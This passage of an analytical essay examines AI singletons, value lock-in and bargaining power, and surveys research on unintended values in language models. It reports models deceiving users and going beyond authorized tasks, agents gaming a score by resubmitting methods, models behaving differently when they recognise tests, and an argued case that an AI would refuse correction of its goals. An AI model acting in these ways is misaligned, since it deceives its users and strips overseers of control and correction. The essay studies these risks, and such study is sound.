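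One commenter on the essay objected that ants do very well without much intelligence, and that swarms of simple programs that copy themselves quickly might outcompete clever ones. The reply was that ants aren't competing with us to rule anything, and that we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt. Another critic doubted that anyone holds the view the essay criticizes, since writers on AI risk have long discussed how an agent's goals might change as its understanding does.

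Even if the essay is right, it gives people little reason to feel safe, because an AI devoted to increasing its own intelligence would seek the same land and energy as a paperclip maximizer. The essay concedes that its argument does not imply that such an AI would love humans.

It also depends on competition, which a singleton ends. The essay treats this as the strongest reply to its case, because a stupid goal only has to win once. Its answer is that a singleton must still watch for threats, repair itself and police its descendants, all of which reward intelligence. That is true, but a paperclip maximizer could value intelligence as a means to those tasks without giving up paperclips. In the discussion, the essay's author also offered Rome and the British Empire as examples of powers that were supreme in smaller worlds but still weakened and broke up. Both had outsiders they could not control,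 so neither was a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and their decline is weak evidence of how one would fare.

### Learning values from human writing

The small-target argument dates from before AI systems learned from huge amounts of human writing. Such a system learns in detail what people praise, forbid and regret, and its developers then train it further to behave as people want, so it doesn't start from a random point among all possible minds. If it acquires human values as it learns language, it acquires the many parts of human morality together, and it is a mistake to multiply their probabilities as if they were independent.

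A participant in the discussion of *Orthogonality is expensive* suggests another way good values and good performance could go together. If AI develops very slowly and the systems don't deceive anyone, developers will delete those that misbehave, and the survivors will tend to be friendly. But this selection requires both conditions, and an accidental singleton is most likely where progress is too fast for it to work.

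The standard reply is that knowing what people value is different from valuing it. A successful con artist, for example, understands his victims well. To predict human writing, a system has to model cruel people as accurately as kind ones, and further training has to determine which it resembles.

This is still the best reason to doubt that an accidental singleton would be indifferent to people, because it concerns how developers actually build AI. Its weakness is that nearly all human writing comes from people who lived among others who could resist them, so very little of it shows what a decent person does with power over everyone. A system could learn ordinary decency thoroughly without learning anything reliable about how to use that much power. Experiments on today's systems can test how far decent behaviour carries over to unfamiliar settings, but they can't give a model real power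 over everyone.

### Why an agent would keep its goals

An AI singleton with bad initial values could presumably rewrite them, since it would be clever enough to rule the world, but it would use those same values to decide whether to do so.

Suppose the AI that protects a forest measures success by the number of trees standing in a hundred years. Its makers ask it to switch to growing wheat for hungry people. It expects a million trees if it keeps its goal, and 50,000 trees plus enough wheat to feed a country if it switches. It refuses, because it counts only trees and gives the wheat a value of zero. Its makers can explain why food matters more, and the AI can understand every word and even predict that people will starve, but none of this changes how many trees it expects from each choice.

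A commenter on *No Universally Compelling Arguments* slightly overstated the case in concluding that an agent of this type never changes its mind about any ethical question. The AI would accept a new goal if its makers could guarantee two million trees in return. Its goals might also shift by accident as it learned, particularly if they were mixed up with the rest of its thinking. And a goal can provide for its own revision, as "do what the voters decide" does. Designs that stay correctable are based on this principle.

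Nobody can force a singleton to change its goals, and people have little to bargain with, since it could take most of what they might offer. Correcting bad values then depends on luck or on a provision for revision that was there from the start. Resistance to change would also protect good values, since an AI that wanted people to flourish would refuse to become one that didn't.

### What corrects a bad government

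States have bad values too, but they rarely keep them for thousands of years. Bostrom attributes this partly to the influence of other societies. Rivals may overtake or invade a state that stagnates or ruins its economy. Its people may emigrate, foreign technology may spread to it, and a more successful society may inspire reform or revolution. A singleton with bad values has no outside societies to correct it in these ways.

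*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives historical examples of change that came from outside a country. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because Germany lost a war. Japan almost completely suppressed firearms while it was isolated, and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The paper also cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in other countries were visibly richer and happier.

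A singleton might also escape the pressures for change that come from inside. Leaders die, and their successors may see things differently. Caplan considers this the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, although an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. AI systems don't age. Soldiers and police can refuse orders or join a coup, but a government whose forces are loyal machines doesn't face that risk. New inventions also upset old regimes, until a civilization has invented nearly everything it can.

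Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could guard against stagnation by deliberately maintaining a variety of societies. People could then move between them, and the societies could learn from each other. A bad singleton might see the same variety as a threat.

### Making values last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make extreme value lock-in feasible. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by AGI and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

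They first argue that computers can store values reliably by keeping many copies and taking a majority vote whenever the copies disagree. If each copy has a 1% chance of an error, and the errors are independent, a majority of three copies is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. Keeping the copies on different continents prevents a single earthquake or fire from destroying them all.

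Accurate storage doesn't guarantee constant behaviour, because an AI has to learn about a changing world and may change its values as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues propose that the institution restart an unchanged copy of the original AI whenever an important question comes up. It could give several copies the same evidence in different orders and compare their verdicts. If some line of thought kept producing disagreement, the institution could forbid it. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress.

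That last resort could undermine the hope that wise minds converge on moral truth. Finnveden and colleagues allow that institutions which pursued philosophy seriously might all end up behaving similarly. If so, lasting lock-in would be possible only for institutions that refused to ask certain questions. A singleton could refuse for a very long time, since it would have no rivals who could gain by asking them.

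They are more confident about storing values and fending off threats than about preventing those values from drifting. They also make claims about what is feasible but say little about what is likely. Most importantly for an accidental singleton, they assume that the institution's founders have solved a relatively easy version of the alignment problem, and they set aside whether a misaligned AI that had taken over could build something equally stable. Such an AI would have to ensure that its copies and successors shared its goals. It might be better at this than we are, but nobody has shown that it would succeed.

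A world government may not need to be perfectly stable at the start. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a world government secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. To last indefinitely, the rulers need their risk of losing power to fall from one period to the next. If the risk stays at 10% per period, they have about a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or some 10,000 years, and the chance keeps falling towards zero after that. If the risk starts at 10% and halves with each period, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

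A Forethought essay describes several ways this could happen. Stalin could have filled the army and the Politburo with copies of himself, had the technology existed. A government that designs its citizens can make them sincerely loyal, so it doesn't need to spy on them. People may also rewrite their own minds so that no evidence could change their religious or political beliefs. The essay estimates that events this century will determine about a third of the variance in how valuable the future is, mostly through causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. That figure is one writer's judgment and doesn't come from a model.

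The essay also shows that lock-in doesn't require a singleton. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could hold them indefinitely, and the balance among many independent powers could become as rigid as a singleton's rule. A multipolar world keeps the outside pressures Bostrom describes only as long as its members can still compete, move and learn from one another.

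### Would power corrupt good values?

The opposite worry is that a singleton could start with good values and lose them. One reader of Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson cited Lord Acton's dictum that power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely. He didn't trust democratic control of a singleton either, because factions would fight over it and majorities can make disastrous choices. Somebody would also have to write the first constitution and then, like George Washington, decline to become king. He preferred a world of contending powers, even with many casualties, because there would at least be times when no one ruled everything.

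Yudkowsky replied that Acton was describing humans. He argued that corruptibility is a specific human tendency, which an AI would not develop by itself. He said the hard parts are creating a friendly AI at all and trusting the people who set it up.

The reply follows from the argument about goal preservation. An AI that wants people to flourish would foresee that becoming a tyrant would defeat that aim, so it would avoid the change. This seems right for an AI designed from scratch with a clear and stable goal. It is less convincing for a system that learned to think by imitating human writing. Such a system might pick up the human response to power from the texts along with human kindness. Anyone who relies on human writing to give an AI good values can't also assume that the AI won't learn this response to power.

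Yudkowsky's reply offers no protection when people hold the power. Forethought's essay adds that those who become dictators are more likely than most people to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, so some of what looks like corruption may have been there before they took power. A dictator also never has to justify himself to anyone who disagrees, and open debate is one way moral views improve.

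### Can values stay put without a singleton?

Some people want a singleton because they expect values to drift without one. Two participants in an online debate about controlling AI disagreed about this. The first argued that competition favours people whose values are easy to hand over to a machine. Someone who wants to fill the universe with simple pleasure can put each new AI to work at once, while someone with subtler values has to wait until researchers know how to make the new system respect them. People who care only about the near future won't wait either. Even if nobody steals anything, the share of the world owned by those who wait shrinks with each advance, and he thought only a singleton could prevent this.

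The other participant agreed that a singleton could help by blocking the technology's use, as it could with any dangerous technology, but he saw no reason to think that only a singleton would work. If research on controlling AI kept up with AI, careful people would not have to fall behind.

They disagree about how much caution slows people down. Suppose that careful people own 90% of the world's wealth, and that the wealth of the hasty doubles every year. If careful people's wealth doubles only every two years, their share falls to 22% after a decade. If it doubles every 1.1 years, they still have 83%. Finnveden and colleagues write that the problem would mostly disappear if AI systems were equally good at gathering resources whatever their final goals. Having complicated values would then not put careful owners at a disadvantage.

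A singleton would stop this kind of drift by keeping anyone from gaining an advantage through haste. This would also protect its own values, which might be very bad if it arose by accident. Defenders of a singleton answer that it is easier to undo than a wave of competing colonists, because it can always dissolve itself and nobody can call the colonists back once they have left for the stars. But it would dissolve itself only if its values favoured doing so, and a paperclip maximizer's would not.

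## What do today's AI systems show about values nobody chose?

Training gives today's AI systems dispositions that their makers never intended, and further training can often weaken those dispositions once someone finds them. The evidence comes from language models, which learn from human writing and which people can still test, retrain or withdraw, so it is mainly relevant to how unintended values arise.

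### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to teach it a task or a style. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues described a side effect, which they called emergent misalignment, in models they had fine-tuned on computer code with security holes. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), these models gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and social views, which had nothing to do with code.

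The models could still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so they had not simply lost their safety training. Later experiments produced the same effect by training Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. The effect could come from a tiny change to the model, a single add-on that shifts its internal calculations along one direction.

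A possible explanation is that training favours anything that makes the examples more likely. A habit of writing insecure code would do that, but so would a general willingness to harm people. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule and found no strong case where a model learned the narrow examples just as well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They also found that misalignment varied across questions, and that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would answer afterwards. The misalignment therefore seems to depend partly on what the model had already learned.

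These experiments count against an assumption the small-target argument depends on, that a model learns each part of human values independently. Models seem to learn dispositions in groups instead. This makes a small amount of bad training data more dangerous, but it also raises the hope that good behaviour spreads in the same way. The experiments don't show that ordinary training produces hostile models, because the fine-tuning data were harmful to begin with.

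### What models choose when they have to choose

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for unintended values in models as their developers had released them. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, requiring an answer of "A" or "B". For most experiments, they asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options to cancel out any tendency to pick the first.

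They then checked whether the answers fitted a single ranking. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is then

Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) ÷ √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes are one unit apart and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the better one about 84% of the time.

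This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models gave circular answers (preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*) in fewer than 1% of the cases sampled. More capable models also had more similar rankings, which the researchers attributed to overlapping training data. If they are right, having several powerful AI systems instead of one wouldn't guarantee much variety in their values.

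The best-known result concerns human lives. The researchers fitted the model's answers for each country to a curve, *U*(*N*) = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*, where *N* is the number of lives. Two groups of lives are worth the same to the model when their values of *U* are equal. On this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

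It is hard to believe that anyone at OpenAI wanted this ranking. But the method can turn a slight leaning into a dramatic ratio. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is

e^((*b*₁ − *b*₂) ÷ *a*).

If the two values of *b* differ by 0.5 and *a* is 1, the rate is about 1.6 lives to one. If *a* is 0.2, meaning the model barely responds to the number of lives, the same gap gives a rate of about 12 to one. Ignoring the number of lives at stake would be a serious fault in a ruler, but a different one from despising Americans.

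### Do the preferences survive a change of format?

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) retested GPT-4o on the same countries. They asked it to compare every pair in both directions, first on a four-point scale that forced it to lean one way, then on a five-point scale with a neutral middle. It again favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, but chose "No preference" for every pair on the five-point scale.

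They concluded that such answers largely result from how researchers ask the question. Their tests of five leading models on general opinion surveys also suggest this. Reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. Neutral answers are also common in many models besides GPT-4o. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models and found that, when neutral answers were available, they made up between 48.2% and 100% of each model's stated preferences.

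To check for sensitivity to wording, Mazeika and colleagues had translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, changed their punctuation, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long software logs. The rankings of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed much the same. But all these checks kept the forced choice, so they don't answer Khan and colleagues' objection.

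A better reply is that a model can express indifference even in a forced choice. For example, it can always pick "A", which gives each option 50% when averaged over both orders. Mazeika and colleagues found evidence that models do this when they have no clear preference. The missing neutral option therefore doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's unequal answers about countries. The model might have a weak leaning that shows only when it has to choose. Or its training might have taught it to answer questions about nationality neutrally whenever it can, regardless of any preferences its other choices would show.

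Either way, forced choices have some relevance to a singleton. A ruler with one shipment of medicine and two countries in need must allocate it somehow, even if by tossing a coin. But nobody has shown that GPT-4o would allocate real medicine in the proportions that Mazeika and colleagues calculated. I would treat the ten-to-one figure as a sign that unintended leanings exist, not as a measurement of their size.

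*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) found milder inequalities. It compared five models' estimates of fair compensation for people's time with what each country's income per person would predict. In Oceania, the models set compensation above the prediction for 64.5% of countries on average. In Asia and South America, they more often set it below. Income is not the only reasonable basis for such estimates, as the paper acknowledges, so a gap isn't automatically a bias. Some models' answers also changed more than others' when the researchers varied the test.

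### Are the values of newer models coherent?

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, questioned whether models have stable values. They took 100 statements from *Utility Engineering* and made seven versions of each, from the least to the most desirable. Versions of a statement about an endangered species, for instance, might range from a slightly slower decline to a full recovery. They then compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each.

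A model with coherent values should pick a better version at least as often as a worse one. For example, it should pick a full recovery over a new hospital at least as often as it picks a partial recovery over the same hospital. A single reversal among the seven versions counts as a failure. Across 16 set-ups, models passed 59.5% of the time on average. The table gives the pass rates for models tested both with and without time to reason before answering.

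| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Mazeika and colleagues reported that coherence grows with model size, but in the GPT-5.4 family the middle-sized model was the most coherent. Reasoning made most models more coherent, but GLM-4.5 was the exception.

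The test is harsh because a dip of a few percentage points counts as a failure, and most models' choices did move broadly in the right direction. It is also lenient toward a model that gives the same answer for all seven versions, which passes because its choices never reverse. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but its choices changed unusually little between versions, so part of its score may come from not responding to the differences.

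Models were most consistent about life and species, and least consistent about religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in the human writing they learned from. If so, it would be misleading to speak of *the* values a model has learned, at least on contested subjects.

The argument that an AI would protect its goals applies only to an AI with definite goals. Current models fit that description only partly, so they may be easier to change than a true paperclip maximizer. But a system with inconsistent values is also harder to predict. If it came to power, nobody could know in advance which of its conflicting values would decide an important question.

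### Changing a model's values

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's preferences. They simulated a citizens' assembly in which a large Llama model played six citizens for each question, with profiles drawn from US census data. They then fine-tuned a smaller Llama model to match the votes. The smaller model's agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, though these questions paired outcomes from the same pool as the training questions. The experiment shows that researchers can move a model's stated preferences towards a target, but no real assembly had approved the target they used.

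In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to research ways to mitigate ten alignment failures. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants) and power seeking, which here meant harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage.

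For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and apply it to a small model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. The method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, a method that raised a model from 40% to 70% on a benchmark scored 0.5, because it gained 30 of the 60 points needed for a perfect result. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores. That mean is zero if any score is zero, so a method that improved one benchmark but not another scored zero overall.

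For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and appeared in almost all of the longer test conversations. Good behaviour can therefore spread beyond the training examples, but here it did so only when the agents trained against more than one benchmark.

The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after an average of 6.4 hours. As Chen and colleagues point out, the comparison favored the agents, because each person's idea got one attempt, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

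One experiment came closer to how a company might build its next model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The early version had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples, and the model trained on them scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. If AI progress became very fast, a project might have to rely on one generation of AI to align the next, so it is encouraging that a weaker model could do much of the work of aligning a stronger one. But the early version had already received some training related to alignment, and the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

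A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, and in some it disguised a plan that broke the rules. The reported results include no such methods.

A more basic limit is that the agents need a benchmark to improve on, so they can't work on a failure nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Both gaps matter for an accidental singleton, whose worst values might well be ones nobody thought to measure.

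### What developers find in their own models

AI companies run their own alignment tests before releasing a model. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had about the same low overall rate of misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, though some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic said the model improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but fell short of the company's more capable recent models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the larger Claude Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview. In these tests, alignment has not steadily worsened as models have become more capable, but the newest model isn't always the best behaved.

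OpenAI had a clearer setback in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes failing to disclose accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorized without checking with them. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model would use external tools when doing so was unsafe.

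The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had also raised concerns. In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the model was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to attack software suppliers without authorization.

These faults may be a by-product of persistence, which OpenAI did want. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted limits. Customers want an agent that finishes the job, and training that rewards finishing could also reward ignoring restrictions that get in the way. OpenAI has not yet established the cause, and the press reports give no failure rates.

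In this recent case, a leading company trained a model for a useful purpose and got conduct it did not want, though overstepping a task is far less extreme than wanting to rule the world. The company noticed and withheld the model, which it could do only because it still controlled the model.

### Good behaviour under test

Passing an alignment test is weaker evidence if the model can recognize the test. Claude Opus 4.6 often could, even when its written reasoning did not mention it. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a related concern about a later model. The evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique claims only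 that Anthropic stated some of its conclusions too confidently, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

Tests can also miss rare failures. If a model does something terrible in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of finding nothing (0.9999^1,000). A company can correct a rare failure after it happens, but a singleton's first serious mistake could be permanent.

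One experiment in *Utility Engineering* bears more directly on power than the others. Mazeika and colleagues rated each outcome by how much power it would give an AI, and separated coercive power from other kinds. Larger models had stronger preferences against outcomes that gave them coercive power, and against futures in which their own preferences had changed. The researchers stress that the second result does not show models actively resisting correction.

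These answers are choices between sentences about imaginary events, the format that Khan and colleagues criticized. If we took them at face value, a larger model would be reluctant both to seize the world by force and to let anyone revise its values. But people condemn tyranny in writing so often that a model could learn to reject it in a questionnaire without this affecting what it does. And a project with a large enough lead might become a singleton without coercing anyone, so even a system that sincerely disliked force might not have that dislike affect its behavior until it already ruled.

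## Does a singleton remove the need for moral agreement?

A singleton can keep the peace without moral agreement because it can impose rules on everyone. But people also rely on agreement to find out what is right and to justify power to those who live under it, and a singleton doesn't do either just by being unbeatable.

The argument that a singleton makes agreement unnecessary has three steps:

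1. Agents with different values can harm or help each other, so each has a reason to accept common rules if the others do.
2. A singleton can enforce rules on everyone without their help, and nobody can harm it.
3. The singleton therefore needs nobody's agreement. Its subjects don't need each other's either, since it will keep the peace between them whatever they think.

Moral agreement here means that agents with different values accept the same rules or aims. Their reasons can differ, as when a Catholic and an atheist both support a law against murder.

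### Morality as a way of living together

The first step relies on a view about what morality is for. In an online debate about whether rational agents would converge on the same morality, one participant defined morality as a way for a community to act on all its members' preferences. Nobody wants to be murdered, so everyone gains if each person refrains from murder as long as the others do too. An opponent replied that this gives an agent no reason to comply if it is too powerful for the others to remove. The first participant answered that only agents interested in settling moral questions would converge, which excludes any singleton without that interest.

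In a similar exchange, one person thought morality was necessary for any agents who live in a society, can cause each other pain or pleasure, and have to divide limited resources. Another added the condition that no agent has much more power than an average citizen. This second person distinguished the morality people believe in from the rules that let people with different moralities live together. Some people think it is wrong to eat insects or to have several sexual partners, but liberal laws don't forbid these things because people expect to disagree about them. An AI could gradually become too powerful for such an arrangement by earning money and using it to run more copies of itself. A third participant thought a mind shaped by dealing with weaker ones might acquire a "conqueror morality" and work out how much it could take from them without using them up.

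In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk from December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge explains the same dependence on equality through evolution. He argues that kindness and friendship evolved because cooperating groups beat lone individuals, and that anger evolved partly to punish cheats. This process requires roughly equal power, gains from trade, and agents who remember how others treated them. It also requires that agents have a limited ability to calculate. A rule against stealing saves people from working out each time whether a theft would benefit them, and an agent that could always do the calculation might not need the rule. A singleton removes the equality of power, which is why Millidge thinks its alignment matters so much.

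Millidge also points out that being more powerful than any one rival is different from being more powerful than all rivals combined. Suppose there are ten states, and the leader is three times as strong as each of the others. If strengths add up, the other nine together are three times as strong as the leader, so it still needs to avoid uniting them against it. The leader could ignore a coalition of all nine only if it were more than nine times as strong as each of them.

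A reply to Millidge in *When does competition lead to recognisable values* accepts that selection may explain many human drives and institutions. But it says that calling the results human values, in the sense that matters to people who fear losing them, may be a "sleight of hand". This seems right, because rules for living together are only part of what people value. A society of machines could trade honestly and punish cheats without containing anyone who enjoys music or loves a child.

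### Hobbes, Hume and Gauthier

The idea that enough power makes agreement unnecessary is much older than AI. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a government are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with allies. Nobody is safe, so they agree with each other to obey a sovereign, who can then settle disputes without further agreement. The sovereign isn't a party to the original agreement and so can't break it.

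Hobbes also considered a ruler who wouldn't need even the original agreement. He wrote that if any man had possessed irresistible power, there would have been no reason for him not to rule everyone as he saw fit. Hobbes used this argument to explain God's right to rule. A singleton fits the description of irresistible power better than any king, since a king depends on soldiers who might stop obeying him.

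In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak to resist or to make humans feel the effects of their resentment. He thought humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not bind people, and the creatures could own no property. This is because he saw justice as a set of conventions that people keep because they are useful to everyone involved. He added that Europeans had been tempted to see American Indians in this way, and had thrown off the restraints of both justice and humanity.

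Under a singleton, people would be the weak creatures Hume describes. In his account, kindness could still protect them, but only if the singleton had humane feelings, which its power does not guarantee.

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) develops the argument most fully. Gauthier tried to derive morality from self-interest, as the constraints that rational agents would accept in a bargain that benefits them all. He acknowledged that when the parties are very unequal, the stronger may gain most by coercing the weaker and would have no reason to refrain. Animals and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality of this kind.

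Gauthier argued that a bargain people will keep has to start from a position without coercion. In his example, masters offer to stop using force if their slaves will go on serving them voluntarily. The masters would save the resources they spend on coercion and the slaves would escape the violence, but once the slaves were free, they would have no reason to keep serving. Ordinary masters who want willing cooperation therefore have a reason to bargain fairly. A singleton has much less of a reason, because it can keep its means of coercion forever.

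### How power changes a bargain

A standard model of bargaining shows how the weaker side's share disappears. Two parties can divide 100 units between them if they agree, and each has a fallback payoff that it receives if they don't. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that they will choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains over their fallbacks. Suppose that utilities are linear, meaning that each extra unit is worth as much as the last. If the fallbacks are *a* and *b*, the first party's share *x* maximizes

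(*x* − *a*) × (100 − *x* − *b*),

which gives

*x* = *a* + (100 − *a* − *b*) ÷ 2.

Each party gets its fallback plus half of whatever the agreement adds.

| Situation | Stronger party's fallback | Weaker party's fallback | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equals | 20 | 20 | 50/50 |
| One party almost self-sufficient | 98 | 0 | 99/1 |
| A singleton that needs nobody | 100 | 0 | 100/0 |
| An unbeatable ruler who needs workers | 40 | 0 | 70/30 |
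| The same ruler, able to punish the workers | 40 | −60 | 100/0 |

The two equals gain 60 units in total by agreeing, and they split this evenly. In the second case, agreement adds only 2 units, so the weaker party gets 1. In the third, it adds nothing, so the stronger party has no reason to bargain.

The last two cases matter because a singleton is impossible to overthrow but may still need people. A human dictator with perfect security would still need farmers. Their labour gives them some bargaining strength, and they end up with 30 units. But suppose the dictator can credibly threaten to make them 60 units worse off for refusing, without losing anything himself. They then lose all 30, so being useful to an unbeatable ruler is poor protection.

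All these figures assume that each party cares only about its own share. A singleton that valued people's welfare might give them most of the 100 units without being asked. People would have no leverage in this model, so what they received would depend entirely on the singleton's values.

### What people could gain from a singleton

Some people would accept this loss of leverage in return for what a singleton could do. Bostrom lists four problems that may be unsolvable in a world with many independent powers. In each, the parties can act sensibly by their own standards and still produce a result that is bad for most people.

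A singleton avoids arms races because it has no rival to arm against. In an arms race, two rivals may both prefer that neither builds a weapon, but each builds it for fear that the other will. This is expensive even if they never fight, and it can end in extinction if they do.

A race to colonize space could be wasteful in a similar way. A colonist who travels slowly to save resources may arrive after a faster one has taken everything. Bostrom cites a 1998 model by Hanson, which predicts that without a singleton such a race would waste resources that everyone could have used.

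Evolution can also select for traits that nobody values. A singleton could change which traits succeed, as in Bostrom's example of a tax on minds that do nothing but compete.

The remaining problem is extreme inequality. One state, group or person might gain a decisive technology and use it to harm everyone else or to take most of the world's resources. Bostrom notes that the winner might then become a singleton, but that one created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

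Projects have more reason to agree to share before one of them wins than after. Suppose ten projects each have a 10% chance of winning all 100 units, and each project's wellbeing is the square root of what it gets, so each extra unit adds less. Racing gives each project an expected wellbeing of 1 (10% of √100). An equal division would give each 10 units for certain, for a wellbeing of about 3.2, so all ten have a reason to sign a treaty. Once one project has won, it has all 100 units and nothing to gain by signing. The fair singleton Bostrom describes depends on an agreement made before anyone wins, and a singleton whose power nobody planned would form without one.

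Yudkowsky's case for global rules rests partly on the same kinds of waste, in defence and in races for resources, and partly on private cruelty. His example is a digital serial killer, whom no rule can reach if it stops at the killer's own border. If a universe has 1,000 independent owners, each with a 0.1% chance of being like the killer, the chance that at least one of them is like him is about 63% (1 − 0.999^1,000). Persuading the other 999 to behave well would not help his captives. The captives can't bargain, so a morality based on mutual advantage would ignore them, and only a rule enforced everywhere could protect them.

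But the singleton itself might be cruel. If it had the same 0.1% chance of being cruel as each owner of an equal share of the universe, the expected share under cruel rule would be 0.1% with or without a singleton. Cruelty would be much less likely to occur at all under a singleton, but if it did, it would cover the whole universe. Global enforcement reduces the expected amount of cruelty only if the singleton is less likely to be cruel than an average owner.

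Besides the risk of a bad singleton, Bostrom thinks some singletons would waste resources on extra layers of bureaucracy. He also thinks creating one by force could be dangerous while other powers can still fight back.

### Could shared law protect people instead?

Hanson hoped that people could be safe without a singleton. In the future he pictured, as Yudkowsky describes it in *True Sources of Disagreement*, AIs with all sorts of motives do most of the solar system's economic work. Humans keep their rights under a legal system that has grown continuously out of today's. The AIs respect those rights because they rely on the same laws and can't coordinate to break them without endangering their own protection.

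Yudkowsky thought the AIs would have no trouble coordinating to cut humans out of the system. An AI could watch all its investments at once and inspect its advisers' source code, so cheating it would be much harder than cheating a human. Yudkowsky also made the related claim that an economy of truly selfish humans might collapse. Hanson replied that economists understand quite well how selfish creatures cooperate, and that such creatures would need to spend only somewhat more on policing.

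Both of them could be right about cooperation, because selfish AIs might keep excellent laws among themselves, but those laws might not have to include people. If the AIs could exclude humans from the law without weakening their own rights, and humans couldn't disrupt the change, the AIs would be in much the same position as the party with a fallback of 100. A multipolar world protects only those whose cooperation or resistance still matters to the powerful, so people could lose their influence even if no singleton forms.

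### When the singleton consists of agreement

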